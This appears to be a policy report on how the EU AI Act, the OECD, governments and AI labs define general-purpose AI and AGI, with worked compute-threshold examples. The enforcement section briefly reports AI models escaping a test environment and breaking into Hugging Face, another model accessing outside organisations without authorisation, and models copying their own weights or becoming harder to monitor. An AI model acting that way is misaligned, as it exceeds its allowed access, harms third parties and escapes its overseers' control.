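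The developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model does not match the most advanced ones. It bears the burden of proof and should supply benchmark results or forecasts. The Commission also advises it to describe the model's architecture, training data and expected use of tools. The Commission does not accept arguments that safeguards make the model safe, because a model that needs safeguards still poses the risk. The stricter duties continue while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the developer, which must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

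The Commission can also designate a model that has not passed 10^25 FLOP if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent under the criteria in Annex XIII. It may do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new and detailed reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

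### Duties and the Code of Practice

Under the basic duties, a provider must document its model for regulators and for firms that build on it, set a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. Providers of models in the stricter tier must also find and reduce dangers. The Act exempts open-source models from some of the basic duties, unless they pose systemic risk.

| Duty | Ordinary general-purpose model | Open-source model without systemic risk | Model with systemic risk |
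|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators on request | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for firms that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for providers based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notification to the Commission | No | No | Yes |
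| Model evaluations, with assessment and reduction of systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Tracking and reporting of serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | No | No | Yes |

The open-source exemption exists because anyone can already inspect a model whose developer has published its weights, architecture and instructions for use. Publishing these does not reveal the training data, so the copyright duties remain. The Commission interprets "open-source" strictly. A licence does not qualify if it permits only research or requires a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of users. The exemption also does not apply if people can use the model only on the developer's own website and that site charges for access or shows advertisements.

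Duties in the stricter tier last for the model's whole life, which the Commission counts from the start of the main pre-training run. Later versions by the same developer usually count as the same model, so the developer must keep reassessing the risks as it updates the product. Serious incidents include cyberattacks and major security breaches, such as a model copying its own parameters out of the company's systems.

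The Act sets out these duties in general terms, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns them into specific measures. The Code covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). Signing is voluntary, and a company can opt out of a chapter, but it then loses the Code's benefits for that subject. Signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance, but the Commission will focus on whether signatories follow the Code and may reduce fines for those that do.

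A company may lawfully decline to sign the Code, but it has the same duties as a company that signs and must show by other means that it complies, for example by analysing the gaps between its own measures and those in the Code. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models. The trade news site PPC Land reported when the guidelines came out that Meta had declined to sign.

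### Worked examples

For many language models, a developer can estimate training compute with a short formula from the guidelines:

$$C \approx 6 \cdot P \cdot D$$

Here $C$ is training compute in FLOP, $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The factor of 6 comes from the operations per parameter for each token: about two when the model processes the token, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more when the training program calculates how to adjust the model. The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. A developer can instead estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by the training time in seconds, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they reached.

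Suppose a company trains a language model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23}$$

The model generates text, and its training compute is about seven times the 10^23 threshold. If its training data cover a broad range of subjects, it is very probably a general-purpose AI model. Its compute is about one-fourteenth of the 10^25 threshold, so the company has only the basic duties unless the Commission designates the model as having systemic risk.

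A larger company uses the same 15 trillion tokens for a model with 400 billion parameters:

$$6 \times (400 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 3.6 \times 10^{25}$$

The law presumes that this model has high-impact capabilities, and the company must notify the Commission. An error of 30% would not change the result for either company. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches the first threshold at about 1.1 billion parameters and the second at about 111 billion.

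One of the Commission's examples is a speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP. It used more compute than the 8-billion-parameter model and it generates text, so it passes both parts of the indicative test. But if it can only transcribe speech, it does not perform a wide range of distinct tasks and is not a general-purpose AI model. Even if it were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, it would stay out of the stricter tier, because Article 51 applies only to general-purpose models.

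Finally, suppose a hospital software firm fine-tunes the 8-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of medical text. The Commission considers a firm that modifies someone else's model to be the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, it asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. A third of 7.2 × 10^23 is 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The firm used:

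$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (1 \times 10^{9}) = 4.8 \times 10^{19}$$

This is one five-thousandth of the amount that would make the firm a provider. To reach it, the firm would have to train the whole model on another 5 trillion tokens. The Commission made the threshold relative because larger models need more compute to process the same data, so a fixed figure would have favoured firms that modify small models.

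If the firm neither knows nor can estimate how much compute the original developer used, it uses a third of the tier's threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for an ordinary model and 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for one with systemic risk. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this is about a seventh of the limit that would apply if the firm knew the true figure. Original developers can reduce this uncertainty for their customers by publishing their training compute.

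A firm that passes the one-third mark when modifying an ordinary model has to document only its modification and the data it added. If the original model has systemic risk, the firm takes on all the duties of the stricter tier and must notify the Commission. When it wrote the guidelines, the Commission acknowledged that few modifications would reach this level, but it expected the number to grow as firms put more compute into adapting existing models.

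### Changes in 2026

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. It changed the definition of a "safety component" in Article 3 and added two definitions for smaller companies, but left Article 3(63) unchanged. None of its 47 recitals mentions a change to the compute thresholds, and an independent online guide, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, found that the amendments rolled back nothing already in force. The Commission's 10^23 test and one-third rule also appear unchanged.

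The omnibus mainly delayed the rules for high-risk systems, which now begin to apply in December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission based its original proposal on a system's intended purpose, but the rules for general-purpose AI models, which lawmakers added later, took effect first.

The omnibus also made smaller changes to how the EU supervises general-purpose AI. It gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the model rules, sole responsibility for most systems whose provider is in the same corporate group as the underlying model's provider. It also removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice general legal validity by approving it in an implementing act. Lawmakers considered such approval unnecessary because codes have limited legal effect.

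### Enforcement since August 2026

Model providers have had to meet their duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model, require safety measures and order a company to withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Companies have until August 2027 to make models they put on the market before August 2025 comply.

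The unit responsible for this work had only 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A week earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the omnibus, Parliament and the Council called on the Commission to give the AI Office adequate resources, including enough permanent staff with technical expertise.

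The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their stricter duties. He had found the office very cooperative before August, but concludes from the requests that it now expects companies to have classified their models, prepared their documents and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. The office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and firms that build on other companies' models.

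More than 30 providers received requests, according to the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). One set of questions covered the safety of the most advanced models. Another covered copyright and transparency, and was aimed particularly at companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks or had not published summaries of their training data. The unit had 36 staff, about one for each provider it contacted.

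In October, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of the AI Office's information requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews, links the requests to the Hugging Face attack and to an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the office judged them insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. One possible difficulty is the exception for research before release, since the OpenAI models were in a test environment when they escaped.

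The Commission has since asked both companies further questions about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the changes each company made to its safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. In late November it was still gathering information.

Critics want the Commission to move faster. Brando Benifei, who guided the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai. The AI Office had no power to compel answers when the attack happened in July, and it sent its first requests within three weeks of gaining that power. But providers of models with systemic risk had already been required for almost a year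 to report serious incidents, so the complaint is partly justified if the Act applied to the models involved.

In an open letter, The Future Society and two other non-profit groups ask the EU to enforce the model rules in full. The AI researcher Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament support the letter. Uuk reports that the signatories want the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, to fine companies or remove models from the market. They also want the EU to be able to check what companies tell it about their compute and test results, because the strictest duties depend on what providers declare. Under the current rules, a developer chooses its own method for estimating whether it has passed 10^25 FLOP.

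## How the OECD and governments outside the EU use the terms

The OECD has 38 member countries, most of them wealthy democracies. In May 2019 it adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, a set of principles that governments commit to follow but courts can't enforce. By 2024, 47 jurisdictions, including the EU, had endorsed them, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*. The AI Act takes its definition of an AI system from this standard, but the standard doesn't define a general-purpose AI model, so the Act's definition of that term came from elsewhere.

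### An AI system, narrow or general

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), in its current wording, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". The system does this for an explicit or implicit objective, and its outputs can influence a physical or virtual environment. The definition adds that systems differ in their autonomy and in how much they adapt after deployment.

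Both a spam filter and ChatGPT meet this definition, because the filter infers from an email whether to block it and ChatGPT infers from a question what text to produce. The definition doesn't depend on how many tasks a system can do, so it covers general-purpose AI but doesn't make it a separate category.

The Recommendation defines four other terms: AI system lifecycle, AI actors, AI knowledge and stakeholders. The phrases "general-purpose AI" and "generative AI" do not occur in its operative text. The introduction calls AI a "general-purpose technology", but only in the economists' sense.

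OECD officials use the phrase more freely when they present the standard. In an OECD press release on the 2024 revision, Secretary-General Mathias Cormann said the new principles would help policymakers keep up "by addressing general-purpose and generative AI". In a report to ministers that year, the OECD (2024) described the rise of AI models "that can be used for many different purposes", such as language models and models that also handle images. This comes close to a definition, but it is not a formal one and gives no test for which models qualify. The glossary in the OECD's 2026 guidance for companies has no entry for general-purpose AI.

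The standard doesn't define an AI model either. It lists models, along with data, code and know-how, as part of the "AI knowledge" that people need to build a system. Sun and colleagues found that many texts define only subtypes, such as "general-purpose AI model", without first defining a model. The AI Act attaches its general-purpose duties to models, which the OECD's vocabulary barely covers.

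### The revisions of 2023 and 2024

The OECD first revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023. It added "content" to the list of outputs to make clear that its AI principles apply to generative AI. It also recognised that objectives can be implicit. This suits language models, since much of their behaviour results from training data and not from goals a programmer wrote down.

Since the broader revision of May 2024, the principles have called for safeguards against risks from "uses outside of intended purpose" and from intentional and unintentional misuse. Uses outside the intended purpose were also a problem in drafting the AI Act, because the Commission's 2021 proposal relied on the purpose a provider had chosen. The OECD asks companies to prepare for people who ignore that purpose, for example by asking a shopping assistant for medical advice. The safeguards only have to be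 appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of the art, so the principle does not specify how far a developer must go.

Several other changes matter for general-purpose AI. Companies should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. They should explain what their systems can and cannot do, and work with their suppliers to manage risks. The revised lifecycle includes adapting existing models to specific tasks, which is how most firms use a general-purpose model.

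These principles apply to every AI system, whatever its breadth or training compute, so a start-up does not have to work out whether its product is general-purpose. Nearly half of the European start-ups surveyed in 2022 might have welcomed that. However, the principles give little indication of how much more the developer of the world's most capable model should do than the developer of a spam filter.

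In January 2026 the OECD approved more detailed guidance for companies. The OECD (2026) sorts companies into those that supply inputs such as data, computing power or models, those that build and operate AI systems, and those that use them. One company can belong to several groups. Its responsibilities also depend on whether it caused a harm, contributed to it or is directly linked to it through a business relationship.

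Suppose a company licenses a language model to a recruitment firm, whose product then rejects older applicants unfairly. Under the guidance, the recruitment firm would have to stop the harm and help to remedy it. The model's developer would have to examine whether it had contributed, for instance by withholding what it knew about the bias. If it had, it would share in the remedy. If it were only linked to the harm through its customer, it should use its influence to get the product changed. How to divide responsibility between developer and customer is the problem that led the EU to regulate general-purpose AI. The OECD can address it without defining that category because its guidance is voluntary, whereas companies that could be fined under a law need to know in advance whether it covers them.

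The two frameworks also use the word "deploy" differently. In the OECD's principles, a company deploys a system when it makes the system available for use, while under the AI Act the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

### Where AI agents fit

An AI agent is a system that can take actions, such as searching the web or running code, to pursue a goal. The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) compares existing definitions of agents with the elements of the OECD's definition of an AI system. A summary by OECD staff, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, distinguishes AI agents from "agentic AI". An agent perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy, using tools as needed. Agentic AI generally consists of several coordinated agents that divide up a complex task and work on it for long periods with little supervision.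 An agent might book a flight, while an agentic system might plan a whole conference, with separate agents for the venue, the travel and the budget.

The comparison covered 18 sources. All of them mentioned objectives and outputs, and most mentioned autonomy, according to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*. Many also mentioned adaptiveness and influence on the environment, but only four mentioned data or input. The OECD's definition already included the main features of agents, so the organisation could treat agents as a kind of AI system and did not need a new category.

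The paper also separates autonomy from agency. A system is autonomous if it can act without direct human involvement, as a thermostat does. Agency requires it to form its own goals, reason over the long term and change its strategy. The paper describes four levels of autonomy:

- The system recommends an action, and a person decides whether to take it.
- The system proposes an action and carries it out if a person approves.
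- The system acts unless a person stops it.
- The system acts without any human involvement.

Autonomy in this sense is independent of generality. A program that only buys advertising space may act entirely on its own, and a chatbot that can discuss almost any subject may take no action. Some definitions of AGI, such as Anthony Aguirre's, require both autonomy and generality, whereas the AI Act does not require a general-purpose AI model to be autonomous.

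### AGI as a scenario

The OECD limits its principles to tangible risks, such as cyberattacks and privacy violations, and studies more speculative risks by examining possible futures. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four such futures, but it is a working paper and does not represent the OECD's official views.

In "Progress Stalls", AI in 2030 can quickly do many tasks that take a person hours, but it remains unreliable and needs a lot of help. In "Progress Slows", it handles clearly defined tasks that take hours or days. In "Progress Continues", it can do many computer-based professional tasks that would take a person a month, while people set the general direction. In "Progress Accelerates", AI matches or surpasses humans at cognitive tasks and can pursue broad strategic goals, revising them when circumstances change.

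The executive summary describes all this without using the term AGI. The term appears in a speculative variant of the fourth scenario. Hobbs and colleagues note that definitions vary, and offer one based on the OECD's nine capability indicators. Each indicator runs from 1 to 5, with 5 roughly equal to human ability. In the main scenario, AI scores 5 on the seven indicators for language, thought, social interaction and vision, and 4 on the two for physical manipulation and robotics. To count as AGI, it has to score 5 on all nine.

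This version of AGI therefore requires robots as capable as people. In the superintelligence variant, AI exceeds human ability on the seven non-physical indicators but only equals it on the two physical ones. Under the more common standard, which covers only cognitive work, the main "Progress Accelerates" scenario already describes AGI, though the paper doesn't call it that. A minister who read that AGI was one of several speculative variants could easily underestimate the AI capabilities in the main scenario.

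Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to the scenarios. They interviewed nine experts, including Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. The experts' expectations for 2030 mostly fell within "Progress Slows" and "Progress Continues", but all nine considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. Some thought superintelligence was possible by 2030, while others doubted that AI would match human abilities within decades. The paper uses information up to October 2025, so AI has already moved beyond the plateau in its first scenario.

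Describing abilities is more practical than asking when AGI will arrive. A labour ministry can plan for software that completes a month's professional work without first deciding whether it is generally intelligent. This approach also let the experts disagree about particular abilities. They expected faster progress in mathematics and programming than in robotics, and disagreed on whether general-purpose systems would dominate the market or share it with specialised ones.

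### The International AI Safety Report

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 mandated a regular scientific review of AI safety. The UK government commissioned the 2026 edition, and the UK's AI Security Institute provided the secretariat, according to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*. Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over its contents. More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel.

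The review covers general-purpose AI. Its first full edition, published in January 2025, defined a general-purpose AI model as one that can perform a wide variety of tasks, or that developers can adapt to do so. This definition resembles the AI Act's but omits the word "competently" and has no compute threshold. It can be looser because it creates no duties for companies. *International AI safety report 2025* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, explains the term to the public with the examples of writing, coding, translating and generating images.

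The 2025 edition's glossary also defined AGI as a potential future AI that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. The experts reviewed general-purpose AI, which might become AGI. This focus suits a review of evidence because researchers can test existing models, whereas claims about AGI are mostly forecasts. The 2025 edition still covered severe risks, discussing loss of control under the heading of general-purpose AI.

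In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues give advice on managing risk, such as combining several safeguards so that one can work where another fails, but they make no specific policy recommendations. They leave governments to decide whether to require any of these measures by law, and therefore where to draw a legal boundary.

The safety review and the OECD's scenarios are linked. Hobbs and colleagues thank members of the review's writing team for their input, and Bengio, who chairs the review, was one of their nine interviewees. According to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, a web page that also presents the scenarios, the scenarios contributed to the 2026 review. The shared preference for "general-purpose AI" is therefore better evidence of a common vocabulary among international bodies than of two groups independently reaching the same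 conclusion.

### Frontier models in Britain and the United States

British policy concentrates on the most capable systems, which it calls frontier AI. The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU endorsed in November 2023, described frontier AI mainly as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The declaration also included narrow AI with similarly dangerous capabilities. A program that only designs proteins could therefore count as frontier AI if it made biological weapons easier to produce, although the AI Act's tier for systemic risk would not cover it.

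The United States government took a similar approach in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 defined a "dual-use foundation model". Lenhart, Adams and colleagues reproduce the definition in a collection of legal definitions for Aspen Digital. The model had to be trained on broad data, be useful in a wide range of contexts, and have at least tens of billions of parameters. It also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it did. The order's examples were helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

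A model met the order's definition even if its developer added safeguards to the product, a position the European Commission later took as well. Until officials could set more precise criteria, the order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The Commission also uses 10^23 as its indicative threshold for general-purpose AI, but to identify broadly capable models rather than a specialised danger. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

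States then passed their own laws. California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a foundation model almost exactly as the European Parliament did in June 2023. It adds a compute threshold, classifying a foundation model as a frontier model if its developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it, including any later fine-tuning. The law places additional duties on "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

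New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The original version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The amendments included the $500 million revenue test.

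| Text | Category | Threshold | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic duties | General-purpose AI model | 10^23 FLOP, as an indication | Wide range of tasks; generates language, images or video |
| EU AI Act, stricter duties | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | Must be general-purpose; Commission can also designate |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Dual-use foundation model | Tens of billions of parameters; reporting above 10^26 operations | Serious risk to security, the economy or public health |
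| California SB 53 | Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | Broad data and many tasks; extra duties above $500 million in revenue |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Also covers distillation costing more than $5 million |

The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example used 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put it in the EU's stricter tier but is only about a third of California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A model trained on the same 15 trillion tokens would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach that threshold. The 8-billion-parameter model would be subject to basic duties in the EU but none under either state's frontier law.

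The Commission's guidelines and New York's original text differ more on distilled models. The guidelines don't count the parent model's compute, so a very capable distilled model can fall below 10^25 FLOP, though the Commission can still designate it. New York's text would have covered such a model automatically if the distillation had cost enough.

California's revenue test has a different purpose from its compute test. Revenue indicates what a developer can afford, so the test makes much more sense as a way to limit the burden on small firms than as a measure of risk. A start-up that raised enough money to train a model with 10^26 operations would be a frontier developer, but with only $50 million in revenue it would avoid the additional duties, even though its model might be just as dangerous as a larger company's.

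Lenhart and colleagues raise two objections to the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and both apply to the American laws too. The first, which resembles LawAI's warning about training compute, is that better data or a better design can make a model more capable while it stays below the threshold. The second is that general-purpose models of any size can lead to misinformation, bias and breaches of privacy. This objection is stronger against a law that covers only frontier models, because the EU also has basic duties for general-purpose models below its threshold. Supporters of the American approach can reply that other laws already deal with discrimination and privacy, and that frontier laws exist to prevent catastrophes.

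### An American copy of the EU's wording

Some American legislators have preferred the EU's category. Law Insider's *General-purpose artificial intelligence model definition* reproduces bill text that repeats the main tests of Article 3(63) almost word for word, along with the exclusion for models used in research and prototyping before release. The bill text leaves out the reference to self-supervised training.

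One version on the same page defines a general-purpose AI *model* as "any form of artificial intelligence system", while another calls it a model that an AI system uses. Under the first definition, a company that builds a chatbot on somebody else's model could dispute whether its product is itself a general-purpose AI model. The AI Act avoids this problem by defining general-purpose models and general-purpose systems separately.

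Connecticut's Senate Bill 2 used this kind of definition. The state Senate passed the bill in 2024 and a revised version in 2025, but Governor Ned Lamont opposed the legislation, and the House passed neither version.

Copying the definition would also have meant copying its gaps, such as the lack of a standard for "competently". Lenhart and colleagues question why the law should assume that only competent models are risky, since incompetence is often the reason for regulating an activity. A state that adopts only the definition also leaves its companies without the Commission's guidance on how to apply it.

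### One Chinese phrase for both terms

In Chinese, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) can mean either general-purpose AI or AGI. *Rengong zhineng* means artificial intelligence, and *tongyong* means general or universal in use. English distinguishes the two ideas by word order and the word "purpose", but the usual Chinese phrase has no equivalent distinction, so a translator has to decide from the context.

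The choice of translation matters most for statements by China's leaders. In April 2023, the Politburo, the Communist Party's main leadership body, called for paying attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, creating an environment that supports innovation, and preventing risks. Many English accounts translated the phrase as "artificial general intelligence". On that reading, the leadership had endorsed the goal of matching human intelligence, which would support the claim that China had joined a race to AGI. If the phrase meant general-purpose AI, the Politburo was backing large models like the one behind ChatGPT, which had been released five months earlier. The published summary of the meeting does not define the phrase.

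In May 2023, the city of Beijing issued a policy to promote the innovative development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. English versions of its title also often use "artificial general intelligence". But the policy's 21 measures concern computing power, training data, large models, practical applications and regulation. Most of these would help a company build and sell a chatbot, and none requires a machine that matches people across cognitive work. "General-purpose AI" is therefore the safer translation for what the policy funds, even if some of the officials and researchers behind it also hoped for AGI.

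The ambiguity also affects translation into Chinese. Chinese versions of the AI Act commonly translate "general-purpose AI model" as *tongyong rengong zhineng moxing* (*moxing* means "model"). A developer in Shenzhen that read this as "AGI model" could conclude that the Act's duties would not apply for years, when they already applied to a language model it was selling in Europe. Adding *mudi*, the word for purpose, makes the meaning clear but makes the term longer and less familiar.

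## The case for AGI as the goal of research

In 2001 or 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Another researcher, Pei Wang, preferred "general artificial intelligence", which follows Chinese word order, but the group disliked how its abbreviation would sound in English.

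### Reviving an old ambition

The idea of a machine that could think about anything is much older than the term AGI. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, predicted that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. By the late 1990s, the best-known success in AI was Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov but could only play chess. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that some researchers thought their colleagues had lost sight of the original goal, so they used the term AGI to return to it.

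The inventor Ray Kurzweil already used "strong AI" for much the same idea. Goertzel and Pennachin rejected that term partly because its opposite is "weak AI", which seemed insulting to the people who had built programs like Deep Blue. Philosophers also used "strong AI" for a different claim, that a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "General intelligence" had the advantage of recalling the *g* factor, the common ability that many psychologists believe IQ tests measure. Goertzel admits that "general" is not quite right either, because every real intelligence is better at some problems than others.

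Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI when the term AGI was new, told Scientific American that it was "a pejorative". In her view, it divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time on limited problems. She pointed out that many of those limited problems, including games, later helped to advance AI as a whole.

The term reached the laboratories through Legg, who founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. It was still awkward to say in public. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* describes a talk in San Francisco that August in which Hassabis began to tell the audience what he wanted to build, then stalled before saying "AGI".

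### Definitions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The company's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI intends to build AGI itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so.

This definition depends on results, regardless of how the machine thinks. A chatbot that waits for instructions would fail the test of autonomy, however clever its answers. A system that only equalled people would also fail, because it has to outperform them. "Most" is the hardest word to apply, because the Charter does not specify whether to count wages or jobs. Software that did all office work but no manual work might meet the definition if wages were counted but not if jobs were.

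OpenAI has recently put less emphasis on the term AGI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles in April 2026. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), they deal less with a future AGI and more with present concerns. The mission itself has not changed, and OpenAI (2026) repeated it at the start of a public policy agenda that June.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, has made AGI more prominent. In August 2026 Hassabis stopped running the laboratory day to day to become chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. He told employees that AGI, which he had worked towards all his life, was "close at hand", according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist*.

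On 16 September, Hassabis, Legg and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, launched the DeepMind Institute to publish essays about AGI and its effects on society. They wanted a broad debate, which they thought society needed to reach a consensus (Curi, 2026, *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*). The first essays covered economic policy, human flourishing and ways to monitor an AI's reasoning. The institute states that its essays are conversation starters and do not represent Google's official view.

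The three directors define AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. According to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, they concede that today's systems still fail at some basic tasks but expect those gaps to close soon. Legg told the *Financial Times* that it was too early to declare that AGI had arrived, though others say it has.

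*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote with thirteen other researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, defines AGI differently, as a system that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. This is the "competent" row of the laboratory's earlier grid. A system could meet this standard and still lack some ability that every healthy brain has, such as learning steadily from experience over many years. It would then be AGI by the paper's definition but not by the one in the institute's launch essay.

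### One learner in place of many tools

The simplest argument for AGI is economic. A firm that wants narrow AI to translate contracts, check invoices and schedule deliveries needs three systems, each with its own data and specialists. A general learner can do all three jobs, and improving it improves its performance on all of them. Genewein and colleagues add that software has advantages over a human workforce. An operator can copy a trained system with everything it has learned, and the copies can share what each learns afterwards.

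They also expect general systems to become very cheap to run. Each year, better hardware cuts the cost of a given amount of computing by a factor of about 1.5, and better algorithms cut the computing a task needs by a factor of about three. Together these make a fixed AI workload at least four times cheaper each year. At a fourfold drop each year, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $244,000 after six years and slightly less than $1,000 after ten.

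Genewein and colleagues call the result "cognitive industrialization", by analogy with the factories that made goods cheap and interchangeable. They note that it would happen even if the best models stopped improving, because it only requires today's abilities to become cheaper. The savings alone are therefore a reason to build general-purpose AI, but not to go on to AGI. The reason to go further is that any work the machines could not do would become a bottleneck. If software did nine-tenths of a project almost for free, people would account for nearly all of the remaining cost and delay, and firms would want to automate their part too.

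The argument also has a mathematical version. Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 to measure an agent's intelligence by its performance in every environment that a computer could simulate:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ is expected to earn in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that environment. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count the most. A chess program earns rewards in only a tiny part of $E$, the set of all these environments, so it scores low even if it never loses a game.

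Hutter also described the agent with the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. A specialised algorithm may beat AIXI on any particular set of problems, but as the set grows broader, AIXI is guaranteed to come out ahead eventually, provided that both have learned from the same data. This theorem makes the preference for general learners precise, but it has limited practical use because no computer can run AIXI. It also doesn't establish whether a real general model, with a finite budget, will beat a collection of specialised programs that cost the same amount to build.

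### Discovery across fields

Hassabis wants AGI mainly for science. In a published conversation, Hassabis and Manyika (2026) discuss questions such as what time and gravity are and how they fit with quantum physics. Hassabis says physicists have made little progress on some of these in more than fifty years. He has always seen AI as "potentially the ultimate tool to advance the frontier of knowledge". On this argument, generality matters because the idea needed to answer such a question may lie in another discipline, where a system trained on one subject would never find it.

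The laboratory's most famous scientific success, AlphaFold, complicates this argument because Genewein and colleagues themselves class it as superhuman in a single domain. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. A supporter of AGI can answer that AlphaFold depended on people who chose the problem and on a public archive of well over 100,000 known protein structures. Few scientific questions are so clearly defined and have so much data available. A general system would be most useful where nobody has yet defined the problem or collected the data.

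Mathematics offers a better test, because AI produced a series of major results there in 2026. Genewein and colleagues mention several:

- OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can produce infinite values in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid.
- It also generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many of them in a form that the proof checker Lean can verify.
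- OpenAI and Anthropic's Claude each produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems.
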